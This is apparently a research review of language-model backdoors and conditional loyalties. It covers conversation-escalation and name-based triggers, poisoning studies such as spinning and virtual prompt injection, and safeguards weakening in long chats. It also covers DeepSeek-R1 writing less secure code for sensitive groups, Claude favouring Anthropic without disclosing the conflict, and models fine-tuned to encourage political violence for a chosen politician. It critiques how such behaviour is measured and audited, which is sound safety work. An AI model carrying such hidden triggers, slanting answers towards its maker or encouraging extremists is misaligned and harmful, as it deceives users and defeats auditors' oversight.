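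Tong and colleagues then swapped the order of the cues in Mistral-7B. With names as cues, the model still refused 86.06% to 98.44% of the time, depending on the level of poisoning. With rare strings, it refused 69.78% to 85.45% of the time. The condition therefore depended much less on order than a rise would. They also gave the model its first cue twice in place of both cues. This almost never triggered refusals with names (0.26% at most), but with rare or optimised strings it triggered them in about three quarters of conversations in some tests. The models trained on names had learned a combination of two particular cues, while some of the others may have learned something closer to a count of odd strings, which is more like a literal sum.

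Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used topics instead of strings as triggers. In one version, the user asks about two kinds of crime in different turns, and the model refuses the first question and answers the second. In another, the user asks something innocent about banks, then a question about robbery. The altered Vicuna-7B gave the harmful answer in 94% and 93% of the test conversations for the two versions, against 12% and 3% for a comparison model trained only on the clean data. When only one of the criminal topics came up, the altered model gave a safe answer 96% of the time. Each condition had only about 100 test conversations, but that is enough to establish differences this large. The final question is harmful in every triggering conversation, and the model refuses it when it is asked alone, so the earlier turns affect the answer.

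It is less clear which feature of the earlier turns matters. A conversation that goes from banks to robbery escalates slightly, from innocent to criminal, so a model that had learned "an innocent opening, then robbery" would pass the test as well as one that had learned "banks, then robbery". A conversation that opened with gardening would distinguish the two, but Hao and colleagues do not describe such a control. They did train separate models on prompts that put both topics into a single message, and those models gave the harmful answer in about 80% of cases, compared with about 20% for clean models. A combination of topics can therefore work within a single message, and spreading it over several turns mainly makes each message look more natural.

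The relevant history can also come from the model. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the cue is an uncommon word in one of the model's earlier answers, chosen because it fits subjects as different as volcanoes and bank accounts. This kind of cue belongs to none of the four meanings of escalation, but it complicates tests for all of them because two runs of the same user messages can contain different replies and therefore different cues.

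### Weakening that nobody planted

Some behaviour changes over long conversations, even in models that nobody has tampered with. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

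Outside studies find similar weakening but often cannot identify which part of a long conversation causes it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) had an automated user press for harmful help over as many as 101 turns, and its findings suggest that a model which refuses at first can become less consistent after repeated attempts. The paper acknowledges that this design makes it hard to separate the effects of repetition, length, accumulated context and the model's own earlier replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) recorded the turn on which a mental-health conversation first crossed a boundary, as a simulated user moved from daily matters towards more challenging requests. The turn number alone doesn't identify the cause, because a breach on turn 12 may come from the cumulative effect of the conversation or just from what the user asked on that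 turn.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, did separate some of these. With three mental-health support workers, they wrote a scripted conversation about everyday tasks and five passing remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The remarks came either all at once on turn 21 or one at a time on turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and a control conversation had none. The rest of the script stayed the same. In the terms of the table above, the number of turns and the sum of cues are fixed, and the last message contains either all five cues or one.

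Most of the six models did far worse when the cues were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations with the cues together and 3% with them apart. For Grok 4.3 the figures were 41% and 3%. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The standard was demanding. On the looser measure of at least suggesting support, GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 71%. The support workers expected almost the same response either way, though one of them lowered the standard in one of nine scenarios.

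The combined message had been edited to read naturally, which might have caused the drop, so Peart and colleagues reran the test with the remarks word for word. The drop remained in all six models. It is unclear how far the result applies to the products people use, because the tests ran without a system prompt, with reasoning switched off and without the extra safety filters that companies add. Still, for most of these models, the contents of the latest message mattered much more than the same contents scattered through the history.

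They also describe earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who gave three assistants the same user messages in three forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when the messages came separately, 50.0% when they formed a five-turn conversation and 87.5% when they came in a single prompt. The single prompt also told the assistant to consider all the earlier statements, so the rise from 50.0% to 87.5% doesn't isolate the effect of putting the messages together.

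### How background weakening passes for a trigger

Suppose an auditor suspects that a fine-tuned model encourages extremists once they have escalated, and finds that it refuses on turn 2 but complies on turn 20. In the previous section's four cells, this looks like a situational trigger, but a model without the fine-tuning would produce the same pattern if its safeguards weakened over the conversation. Swapping politician A's name for B's does not distinguish the two explanations, because both a planted situational trigger and ordinary weakening should appear with either name.

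The auditor needs the original model at both lengths. The quantity of interest is

[P_tuned(long) − P_tuned(short)] − [P_base(long) − P_base(short)]

where each P is the rate of the target behaviour. If the fine-tuned model goes from 5% to 40% and the original from 5% to 30%, the fine-tuning accounts for 10 points of the rise and not 35. (These figures are invented.) Comparing the two models only in short conversations would show no difference at all, and comparing them only in long ones would miss how much of the behaviour was there from the start.

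Even those 10 points do not establish that somebody planted a trigger, because fine-tuning may have made the safeguards weaken faster as a side effect. A better comparison is a third model, fine-tuned on similar conversations of similar length in which the target behaviour never occurs. An auditor who receives a finished model usually cannot train this third model, though researchers who build their own model organisms can.

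Models that nobody has tampered with can also show patterns that look deliberate. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated users in growing distress, with and without a delusional belief, and checked whether the model directed them to help. Once the user mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others, the open model OLMo-3-7B intervened at least once in 66% of the conversations without delusions and 22% of those with them. The models still recognised the distress when prompted to rate it, calling it moderate in at least 88% of the final turns even with delusions present. An auditor who found this pattern in a suspect model, with no baseline for comparison, could easily conclude that somebody had trained it to withhold help from deluded users.

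A planted behaviour can also be mistaken for the ordinary decline of a long chat. In another experiment from *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, the planted behaviour is to answer in one sentence from the ninth turn onwards. GPT-4 rated those answers about 1.9 to 3.3 points lower out of ten than the clean models' answers, but they stayed fluent and on topic, so a user would probably blame the length of the chat. Plotting quality against turn number would help tell the two apart, because a planted threshold should appear as a sudden drop at the same turn in every conversation. The plot would help less with a trigger defined by meaning, because different users reach the condition at different times and average quality may decline as gradually as it does in an ordinary long chat.

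### Has anyone isolated the rise?

None of these studies shows a planted behaviour that depends on the rise itself, with the final message held fixed. This is partly because of how the field measures success. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) observes that conversational backdoor studies may spread a trigger over many rounds, but they still judge success by the response after the trigger is complete. This tests whether the full set of cues works. To test whether it also matters how the conversation reaches those cues, a study would have to compare different ways of reaching them.

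*Lost in Delusion* comes closest to testing whether it matters how a conversation reaches a given situation, though its models had no planted disposition. Aquilina and colleagues ran 16-turn conversations that all ended with the same phase, four turns of moderate distress with talk of harm. Before that, distress either rose evenly, reached a moderate level early and stayed there, or stayed mild until a late jump. Which of these schedules a conversation followed had a negligible effect on how safely the models behaved on average.

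This is decent evidence that the pace at which a user's distress rises has little effect on models not trained to react to escalation, at least in conversations this short. It is weaker evidence about whether the rise itself matters, because distress increased on all three schedules, and no simulated user was in crisis from the first message or calmed down before the end. The early-plateau schedule also contained more distress in total, so the pace was not the only difference between schedules. A model trained to react to escalation might well respond to something that ordinary models ignore.

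The politician experiment leaves the same ambiguity, since a supporter of A who has escalated has usually also sent an extreme last message. Resolving it would require the reordering in the table, which shuffles the user's earlier messages and leaves the final one in place. The model's earlier replies would also have to stay fixed, because if the model wrote new replies to each shuffled version, any difference at the end could come from what it had already agreed to. Aquilina and colleagues found that in delusional conversations, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer safety interventions (a correlation of −0.44), while in conversations without delusions the association was mildly positive. The closest test so far with a planted trigger is the order swap by Tong and colleagues, but it used pairs of strings and names, which cannot become more extreme.

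## Behaviour tied to a named person, company or group

Experiments on names tend to have better controls than experiments on escalation, because a tester can replace one company's name with another and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They provide fairly good evidence that a name can change what a model does, but weaker evidence of why, since the name could be acting as a cue, as the topic, or as a sign of who would benefit.

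### Names planted as cues

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained summarisation, translation and text-continuation models to slant their output whenever the input contained a chosen word. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so a "spun" model can produce one that is both acceptable and flattering, whereas an ordinary backdoor forces a fixed wrong answer.

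For each test article, the evaluation compared the spun model's output on the original text with its output after the trigger had replaced another name. It also included the untouched model's output on the altered text, to check whether the name alone made output more positive. With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, a sentiment classifier rated 65.3% of the spun model's summaries positive, against 40.3% without the trigger and 41.2% for the untouched model. The summaries stayed about as close to human-written ones as before.

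Real names also raised the share of positive summaries, to about 70% for Twitter, Mercedes and Michael but only 49.6% for David Attenborough. Invented names raised it about as much, to 68.0% for "Mark De Man" and 69.1% for "Marsha Mellow". A model has no information about Marsha Mellow or what would help her, so the name must be acting as a cue. The classifier also scored the tone of the whole summary rather than its attitude to the named party. For example, the praise in one positive summary is mainly for an escaped lion, which it describes as "badass".

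To detect spinning, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inserted 40 company names into test articles, one at a time, and measured how much each name changed the output. The test correctly identified Twitter as the trigger, but Facebook also changed the output by an unusual amount, probably because the two names have similar meanings to the model. The method can find the trigger only if it is on the list, and an auditor whose list included Facebook but not Twitter might have identified the wrong company.

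The patent results show why the comparison should include the untouched model. The spun model's patent summaries were positive 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 44.3% without it, while the untouched model's were positive 83.6% of the time. Most of the gap between the spun model's two rates arose because training made its summaries less positive when the name was absent.

### An instruction that applies to one topic

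*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses a topic of discussion as the trigger. Its models behave as though an extra instruction followed the user's message, but only when the message fits a chosen scenario, and nobody has to insert the instruction while the model is in use. If the scenario is discussing Joe Biden and the hidden instruction is to describe him negatively, a request to analyse his health care plan gets a negative analysis, while requests about other things get normal answers.

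The researchers trained the behaviour into Alpaca 7B, an early open model, by replacing 1% of its fine-tuning data. They then used ChatGPT to classify whether the model's answers to 200 test requests per topic were negative about that topic.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, clean data | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca, plus ordinary answers about the topic | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
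| Alpaca, plus answers to unrelated requests, written under the hidden instruction | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca, plus answers about the topic, written under the hidden instruction | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| The model that wrote those answers, given the instruction openly | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

The second row is the most useful control. That model was trained on the same requests about Biden as the poisoned model, but with ordinary answers, and the sentiment of its answers about him hardly changed. So the effect comes from the slant of the training answers, not from training on more text about him. The last two rows nearly match, so the poisoned model behaves much like its teacher when the teacher is explicitly told to be negative.

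Yan and colleagues describe the condition as discussing Biden, which would make him the topic. But most requests that discuss Biden presumably also name him, so these rates can't rule out that the model is responding to his name. To measure how targeted each attack is, Yan and colleagues also wrote requests of the same types about other subjects. These test whether Biden in particular matters, but don't distinguish between his name and discussion of him. Requests that describe Biden without naming him would help separate the two.

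### Why a change of tone is not service

It is tempting to say that a model which runs Biden down is working for his opponents. The abortion column is a good reason to resist this. The same method gave the model a slant on abortion, and abortion has no interests for a model to serve. An unreviewed model card, ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, offers a sillier example. It describes small models with a planted preference for Coca-Cola or Pepsi, and lists beside them a model that believes *Shrek* is the greatest film ever made. The card files all of these under "principal", but a belief about a film is quite different from a tendency to act for somebody. (The card reports no measured rates for any of them.)

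Praise usually benefits a company, so testing whether a model acts in the company's interest requires a case where praise would not help. Suppose a competition regulator asks whether the company faces serious rivals. A model disposed only to praise the company might say that nobody can match its products, which could do the company great harm. A model that served the company's interests would emphasise the competition instead. It might also admit a small fault to make its other claims more believable, or stay silent about a scandal. A sentiment classifier could miss this behaviour because it would score some of those replies as neutral or hostile.

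Testers can also look inside a model and measure whether what an entity stands to gain or lose affects the model's decisions. But most of the evidence from released models consists of outputs that shift when a name changes. Outsiders do not know what went into those models' training, so several explanations are possible. The developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately. The model may have absorbed associations with the name from its pretraining data, the text it was first trained on. It may have learned which company made it and treat that company differently. Or the name may only signal a sensitive topic, in which case many other names would have the same effect.

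### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive names

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks. CrowdStrike added phrases to the prompts about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", all irrelevant to the tasks. It tried 121 combinations of phrases, including one with no phrases, and ran each task five times per combination. It used the raw model, so any effect had to come from the model itself and not from filters in DeepSeek's app.

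When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. The law and security publication Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

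That comparison changes two things at once. Code for an industrial control system might be worse wherever the system is, so the matched control would be the same system based in the USA, or with no location. CrowdStrike's list included both phrases, but the company doesn't give the rate for that pairing. The gap could also be due to chance. Each combination produced 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable replies and 19% is about 48. If the replies were independent, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. A gap of 8 points would be suggestive on its own, but it is much weaker evidence when picked from 120 combinations.

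CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. This is better evidence than the single figure, since the effect would be unlikely to fall by chance on subjects that Beijing finds sensitive. Another language model scored the code, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 replies. But if that model could see the group's name in the code, the name might have affected the scores as well as the code itself. Removing names before scoring would prevent this.

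R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its visible reasoning included a description of the group as sensitive and a plan for a full answer, but the output was a one-line refusal. Deliberate training is a fairly natural explanation for the refusals, because Chinese rules require AI services to follow official values, but a less natural one for the insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations that then affected its coding, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

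CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, Meta's open model, on R1's answers. This model showed largely the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. Llama did not share R1's pretraining, so the smaller model may well have learned the biases from R1's answers. Running the same prompts on the original Llama would test this, but would not show where R1 got the biases.

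Besides acting as a cue, the name in these prompts describes the customer. Insecure code for Falun Gong would harm Falun Gong, and somebody could read that as R1 serving the Chinese state. To test this reading, a prompt could keep the name but reverse who benefits, for example by requesting code for a government office that monitors Falun Gong. A model acting for the state should write that code as securely as usual, while a model with bad associations with the name should still write worse code. A group that is controversial mainly outside China would be the natural comparison for testing whether any sensitive subject has the same effect. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, but its published figures don't show how that phrase compared.

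### Claude and Anthropic

The evidence on Claude is much more detailed. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would pop within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI that would only make sense if the bubble lasted. Each model answered 1,000 times per company for each of three wordings of the prompt. There was also a version with no investment.

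Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of the other five. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Qureshi says that Claude's estimate fell for Anthropic but not for Google or OpenAI, which is slightly stronger than these figures support. Because they compare Anthropic with the average of five rivals, they show that Claude treats Anthropic differently but leave open whether the other names also affect its estimate.

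The gaps change with the wording of the question, so the smaller ones are weak evidence of bias. GPT-5.5, which shows no overall bias, gave a probability 1.0 point higher for OpenAI in one wording and 0.7 points lower in another. With so many answers, neither shift is plausibly sampling noise, so a one-point gap means little even when it is statistically significant. Opus 4.7's gap was clearly larger, ranging from 5.0 to 8.1 points across the three wordings. Opus 4.8's ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and Opus 4.6 showed practically no gap in one wording.

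A model might reasonably have read the question as partly about the company, and models sometimes discussed the company's prospects in their reasoning. Betley and colleagues ran a second test to rule this out. The user quoted a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tagged one company, and asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence using language models. Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly.

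The second test makes it harder to explain the effect as an attempt to benefit Anthropic. A high estimate makes everyone who builds language models look good, whichever company the post tags. If Claude were raising its forecast to help Anthropic, it would have much the same reason to do so when the post tagged Google. Here the name looks more like a cue that calls up optimistic associations. In the bubble question, however, a low estimate encourages the user to invest in the company they named, so Anthropic could benefit when it is that company.

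In a third test, the user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. Anthropic was either the current employer or the company making the offer. Another model scored how strongly each paper's description supported taking the offer. All the Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer.

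The name appears on both sides, so its presence alone can't explain this. But a model that associates Anthropic with being a good place to work would show the same pattern without any disposition to help it recruit. A variant of the bubble question could separate these explanations. The user would own shares in several AI companies and plan to move the money into Anthropic if a crash looks likely, believing that Anthropic would survive one. A high estimate would then help Anthropic, so a model disposed to help the company should raise its estimate, while a model with only positive associations should still lower it.

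Agents also show the effect in ordinary work. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, all written by one model but randomly labelled as coming from four. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured GPT-4o's label on general questions but not on proofs. The preferences may partly reflect a belief that some models are better than others, although the agents' ratings of the models' abilities did not match their choices. In a separate exploratory experiment, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is closer to acting for somebody than a shifted forecast is.

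The sensitivity of the topic probably doesn't explain the bias, because the bubble question raises the same topic whichever company the user mentions. Anthropic also probably didn't train Claude to favour the company deliberately. Its published constitution for Claude, which sets out the values Claude is meant to have, says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. But the constitution also discusses Anthropic's mission and calls Claude central to the company's commercial success, so Betley and colleagues suggest that training on such ideas could have produced the bias by accident. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating revenue as a goal in itself, and GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI outside the grading task. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

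Knowledge of its maker could explain Claude's behaviour, but it can't be enough by itself to make a model favour its maker, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly *against* Google in both forecasting tests. Pretraining could also explain the behaviour if public writing about Anthropic is unusually favourable. If GPT and Gemini also gave a lower estimate when asked about an investment in Anthropic, that would point to the name's general reputation. Telling Claude that another company had built it would test the maker explanation, though a model may not believe this.

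This behaviour does not make Claude secretly loyal in the sense used earlier, because there is no sign that anybody intended it. Claude was still uneven in disclosing conflicts of interest. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned one but rarely said that it had affected their answer. When Anthropic made the job offer, Fable 5 mentioned one in 57.6% of its reasoning summaries, while most other models did so in under 1% of their answers on that task. Betley and colleagues mostly developed these tests on Claude, so the results are poor grounds for ranking it below its competitors.

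### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In the Grok 4 case of July 2025, the model treated Musk as an authority by looking up what he had said when asked a politically sensitive question. The division into cue, topic and beneficiary leaves out this role. Musk was not the cue, because the user did not need to name him, and he was generally not the topic. He was not obviously the beneficiary either, since a person's stated opinion on a war or an election may not serve his interests.

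xAI's explanation, that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origin, is plausible. A model that must give an opinion and has none might well look for its maker's. But xAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, and two others predict the same searches. Somebody could have trained the model to defer to Musk, or it could have read so much text linking Grok with Musk that it connected the two without any reasoning about who made it.

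A tester could change the model's stated maker and ask the same questions. If xAI is right, the model should stop consulting Musk, and perhaps start consulting the head of the other company. If it learned to defer to Musk in particular, it should carry on as before. The pretraining explanation is harder to isolate, but keeping xAI as the maker and giving the model a name other than Grok would be a start. (A model's own name can act as a trigger too.)

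The model may also look up Musk's opinion without adopting it. To check, the tester could supply search results in which Musk appears to hold the opposite view and see whether the answer reverses. If it does, the answer depends on his opinion. Testing whether the model also serves his interests would require a question on which his interests conflict with his stated views, such as one about a policy that he has publicly supported but that would cost his companies money.

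## An experiment that varied the situation and the principal separately

The politician experiment is the only one described so far that varied both how extreme the user was and which politician the user supported, and measured each effect in the same models. Its results fit a conjunctive condition well. The strength of this evidence depends on what the test conversations contained and how Lamerton and Roger scored them.

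### Training data

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters. They wanted each model to encourage extreme action, such as political violence or sabotage, only when the user held extreme views and acting on them would help A. In all other conversations, the model was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

The training file contained 60,237 multi-turn conversations written by other language models. About 65% were positive examples, in which an extreme user wants to do something that would help A and the model encourages it. The rest were two kinds of negative examples, in which the model refuses. In wrong-activation negatives, the conversation superficially resembles a positive example but the user does not meet the condition. In wrong-principal negatives, the user is extreme but supports a comparable politician, such as another Western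 head of state.

The negatives contradict two simpler rules that a model could learn from the positive examples alone. The wrong-activation negatives count against encouraging anyone who talks about A, and the wrong-principal negatives count against encouraging any extreme user.

Training also penalised the models for drifting from the original Qwen on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On WildChat conversations not used in training, the next-word probabilities of all three models stayed very close to the original's (a divergence below 0.006 nats). This is good evidence that the models behave normally in everyday use, but it is little evidence of how they treat extreme users in general, since everyday chats presumably include few users who are working themselves up to violence.

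### Results for the three main models

Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 500 new conversations. In 200 of them, an extreme user wanted to help A, so the target behaviour should appear. In another 200, the politician was A but the user did not meet the condition. In the last 100, an extreme user supported one of eight other politicians. Grok-4 wrote the test conversations, while DeepSeek and Llama models had written the training file. The test also used types of user, writing styles and patterns of escalation that were not in the training conversations.

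Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each reply separately, with the earlier conversation as context. A conversation counted as an activation if the judge found the target behaviour in any reply. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 70.0% (63.3–75.9) | 69.5% (62.8–75.5) | 70.0% (63.3–75.9) |
| Activation selectivity | 98.0% (95.0–99.2) | 98.5% (95.7–99.5) | 97.5% (94.3–98.9) |
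| Principal selectivity | 99% (94.6–99.8) | 100% (96.3–100) | 100% (96.3–100) |

The models misfired in 4, 3 and 5 of the 200 conversations where the user did not meet the condition, and in 1, 0 and 0 of the 100 about other politicians. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The activation rates are nearly identical, so on this test the smallest model learned the condition about as well as a model twenty times its size.

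A conversation counts as an activation if any reply shows the behaviour, so longer conversations have more chances to count. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of showing the behaviour, 41% of five-turn conversations would count, compared with 79% of fifteen-turn ones. The judge scored 34,447 replies in 3,500 conversations across the whole project, or nearly ten per conversation, but the paper does not give the average length for each set. A difference in length could not plausibly explain a gap between 2% and 70%, though it could distort smaller gaps.

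The choice of test conversations matters more. In a forum post on the same project, Lamerton and Roger report results on held-out conversations from the same source as the training data. On these, the 7B model activated in 93% of conversations that met the full condition, but also in 27% of those with the wrong situation and 6% of those with the wrong politician. The corresponding rates were 85%, 25% and 7% for the 1.5B model, and 87%, 15% and 0% for the 32B model.

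The models may react less to unfamiliar text, but that would explain only part of the difference, because the 7B model's activation rate fell by a quarter between the two tests while its misfires in the wrong situation fell by more than nine tenths. Grok-4's wrong-situation conversations may also have been easier to tell from the positive ones, or the post and the paper may describe different versions of the models. Whatever the reason, the 7B model's 98.5% figure can't be assumed to hold on other tests. The model might misfire about a quarter of the time on wrong-situation conversations that come closer to meeting the condition.

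Test difficulty also affects the comparison with the plain backdoor and its sunset remark. The backdoor's activation rate jumped to 100% between 640 and 896 training examples, while the loyalty reached only 70% after training on the full file. But the backdoor's test repeats the exact sentence from training, while the loyalty's test uses a new writer and new kinds of user. On conversations more like its training data, the loyalty reached 93%, so the harder test may account for much of the 30-point gap.

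Training two more models would show whether the condition or the behaviour made the loyalty slower to learn. One would give extremists tailored encouragement after the sunset remark, and the other would print the fixed declaration of love whenever an extreme user wanted to help A. If the second model took as long to learn its behaviour as it took to instil the loyalty, that would mean the condition slowed the learning.

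### The model trained without negative examples

Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model on positive examples alone to find out how much of the selectivity came from the negative examples. This model made enough errors to compare, so we can infer more about what it learned than we can about the main models, whose scores were near-perfect.

| Test conversations | Number | Activations | 95% interval | Gap from the full condition |
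|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme user whose plan favours A | 200 | 77% | 70.7–82.3 | – |
| User without extreme views | 100 | 5% | 2.2–11.2 | 72 points |
| Extreme user who supports another politician | 100 | 19% | 12.5–27.8 | 58 points |
| Extreme user who opposes A | 100 | 39% | 30.0–48.8 | 38 points |

The margins of error on the gaps are roughly 7, 10 and 11 points at these sample sizes, so all three gaps are real differences between the sets. Whether each gap isolates one factor depends on how well the sets match.

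The 72-point gap estimates the effect of the user's extremity when the politician is A, but the two sets of conversations are not perfectly matched. In the published non-extreme example, the user feels helpless watching A's latest move and sounds more like a critic of A than a supporter, so the gap may partly reflect allegiance. The paper's appendix also calls the non-extreme set "generic non-extreme content", so some of its conversations may not be about A.

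The 58-point gap estimates the effect of replacing A with someone else while the user stays extreme. Here too, the published examples differ in more than the name. The supporter of A asks how to deal with enemies permanently, while the supporter of the other politician asks what a committed supporter could do to make a real impact, a much milder request. If the full sets differ in the same way, some of the gap is due to the milder requests rather than the change of name.

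The 38-point gap is between two conditions that both have A as the topic but differ in who would benefit. Together with the 58-point gap, it gives a rough split of the principal's effect. About 20 points come from A being the topic (39% against 19%), and the other 38 come from the plan favouring A. The 20-point figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and an extreme opponent of A may also differ in tone from an extreme supporter of someone else.

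These rates also allow a test of whether the situation and the principal work together or just add up. If extremity and A each raised the rate by a fixed amount, whatever the other factor, then in the notation of the four cells

P(s = 1, A) = P(s = 0, A) + P(s = 1, B) − P(s = 0, B)

The first two terms on the right are 5% and 19%, so the full condition would produce the behaviour at most 24% of the time, but the observed rate is 77%. For the main 7B model, the same calculation predicts at most 3%, and the observed rate is 69.5%. Nobody measured the last term, P(s = 0, B), but any value above zero would lower the prediction. This is the best evidence in the paper for a conjunctive condition, provided the judge scored all the sets the same way.

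The headline selectivity figures pool a test of the situation with a test of who benefits, so they leave out much of this detail. The model without negatives has a reported activation selectivity of 78%, which is one minus its activation rate of 44 in 200 conversations. Users without extreme views account for 5 of those activations, and extremists opposed to A account for 39. The separate selectivities are 95% and 61%. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of conversations, and the same model would have scored 86.5% with 150 of the first kind and 50 of the second. Pooling hardly matters for the main models because they have so few misfires. Even if all five of the 32B model's misfires came from one half of the set, its misfire rate there would be only 5%.

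The forum post again reports different results for the model without negatives. On conversations like its training data, the model activated in 91% of those that met the full condition, 74% of those with the wrong situation and 18% of those with the wrong politician. These figures make it look much more like a named-principal disposition, since having the wrong politician reduced activation far more than having the wrong situation. Lamerton and Roger do not break down the 74% in the post, so part of it could come from extremists opposed to A. Even so, an auditor who saw only one of the two tests could easily put this model in the wrong row of the table.

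### One politician accounts for half the leakage

The 19 activations for other politicians were unevenly spread. The model showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations (53%) for the politician with the highest rate, whom the paper labels B₁. For the other seven, the counts were 1 of 4, 2 of 9, 3 of 16, 1 of 6, 2 of 23, 1 of 14 and 0 of 11 (0% to 25%). Lamerton and Roger say that the model showed the behaviour most often for the politicians who most resemble A, and conclude that it had learned a loyalty to a category of politician.

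The evidence for B₁ is solid, with an interval of 31% to 74%, compared with 12% (10 of 83) for the other seven politicians combined. The differences among those seven are no larger than chance would produce, so the paper's ranking by resemblance depends mostly on B₁. Readers cannot check the ranking because the paper withholds all the names and gives no score for how closely each politician resembles A.

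The model may leak to B₁ because it learned a category that includes both A and B₁. But if B₁ is a close ally of A, a plan that helps B₁ may also help A, so a model that responds to who benefits would leak without having learned any category. Testing an opponent of A with a similar background and style would separate the two explanations, because that person would resemble A but not be useful to A.

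### How the judge scored the conversations

The paper prints the judge's instructions in full. They define the target behaviour as encouraging extreme actions that benefit a named principal. They also list four edge cases and give a verdict for all but one, in which the model encourages extreme action that benefits somebody else. The paper doesn't specify whose name the judge saw when the user supported another politician, though the placeholder in the printed text seems to stand for A throughout.

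Suppose a model encourages every extreme user, whoever that user supports. If the judge looks for benefit to B in the conversations about B, it will flag most of them, and the model will correctly appear to have a situational trigger. If the judge looks for benefit to A in those same conversations, it will flag almost none, and the model will score nearly 100% for principal selectivity.

The results for the model without negatives suggest that the judge was not that strict. The judge flagged 39 of that model's 100 conversations with extremists who opposed A. Encouraging those people would hardly benefit A, so either the judge often flagged conversations without requiring a benefit to A, or the model gave A's opponents plans that helped A, which seems much less likely. Human checkers also agreed with the judge on all six flagged conversations they sampled from the wrong-situation set, which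 includes A's opponents.

If the main models had been encouraging supporters of other politicians, a judge this loose should have flagged at least some of the cases, but it flagged at most one in 100. In a separate audit, scores for general harmfulness, which did not depend on benefit to A, were higher for A than for four substitutes on three of four measures. So the high principal selectivity is probably real. Labelling each reply separately for whether it encourages extreme action and for who would benefit would remove the doubt. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Lamerton and Roger withheld the models and training data to avoid spreading harmful behaviour tied to a real politician.

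They checked the judge against hand labels on 50 conversations from across their models. The judge agreed with the labels on 45 and wrongly flagged the other five. Three of those errors came from a sample of ten flagged conversations about other politicians, so the true count for the model without negatives may be nearer 13 than 19. A sample of ten gives a very rough error rate, so anything from about 8 to 17 is plausible.

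The same correction should apply to the full condition, where the judge was wrong about 2 of 14 flagged conversations. It would lower the 77% to about 66%, and the main 7B model's 69.5% to about 60%. The gap between A and other politicians would shrink from 58 points to about 53, so the conclusion still holds. Lamerton and Roger say the judge's false alarms make their activation and selectivity rates slight overestimates. That is right for activation, but false alarms in conversations that lack part of the condition lower the measured selectivity, so the true selectivities should be slightly higher.

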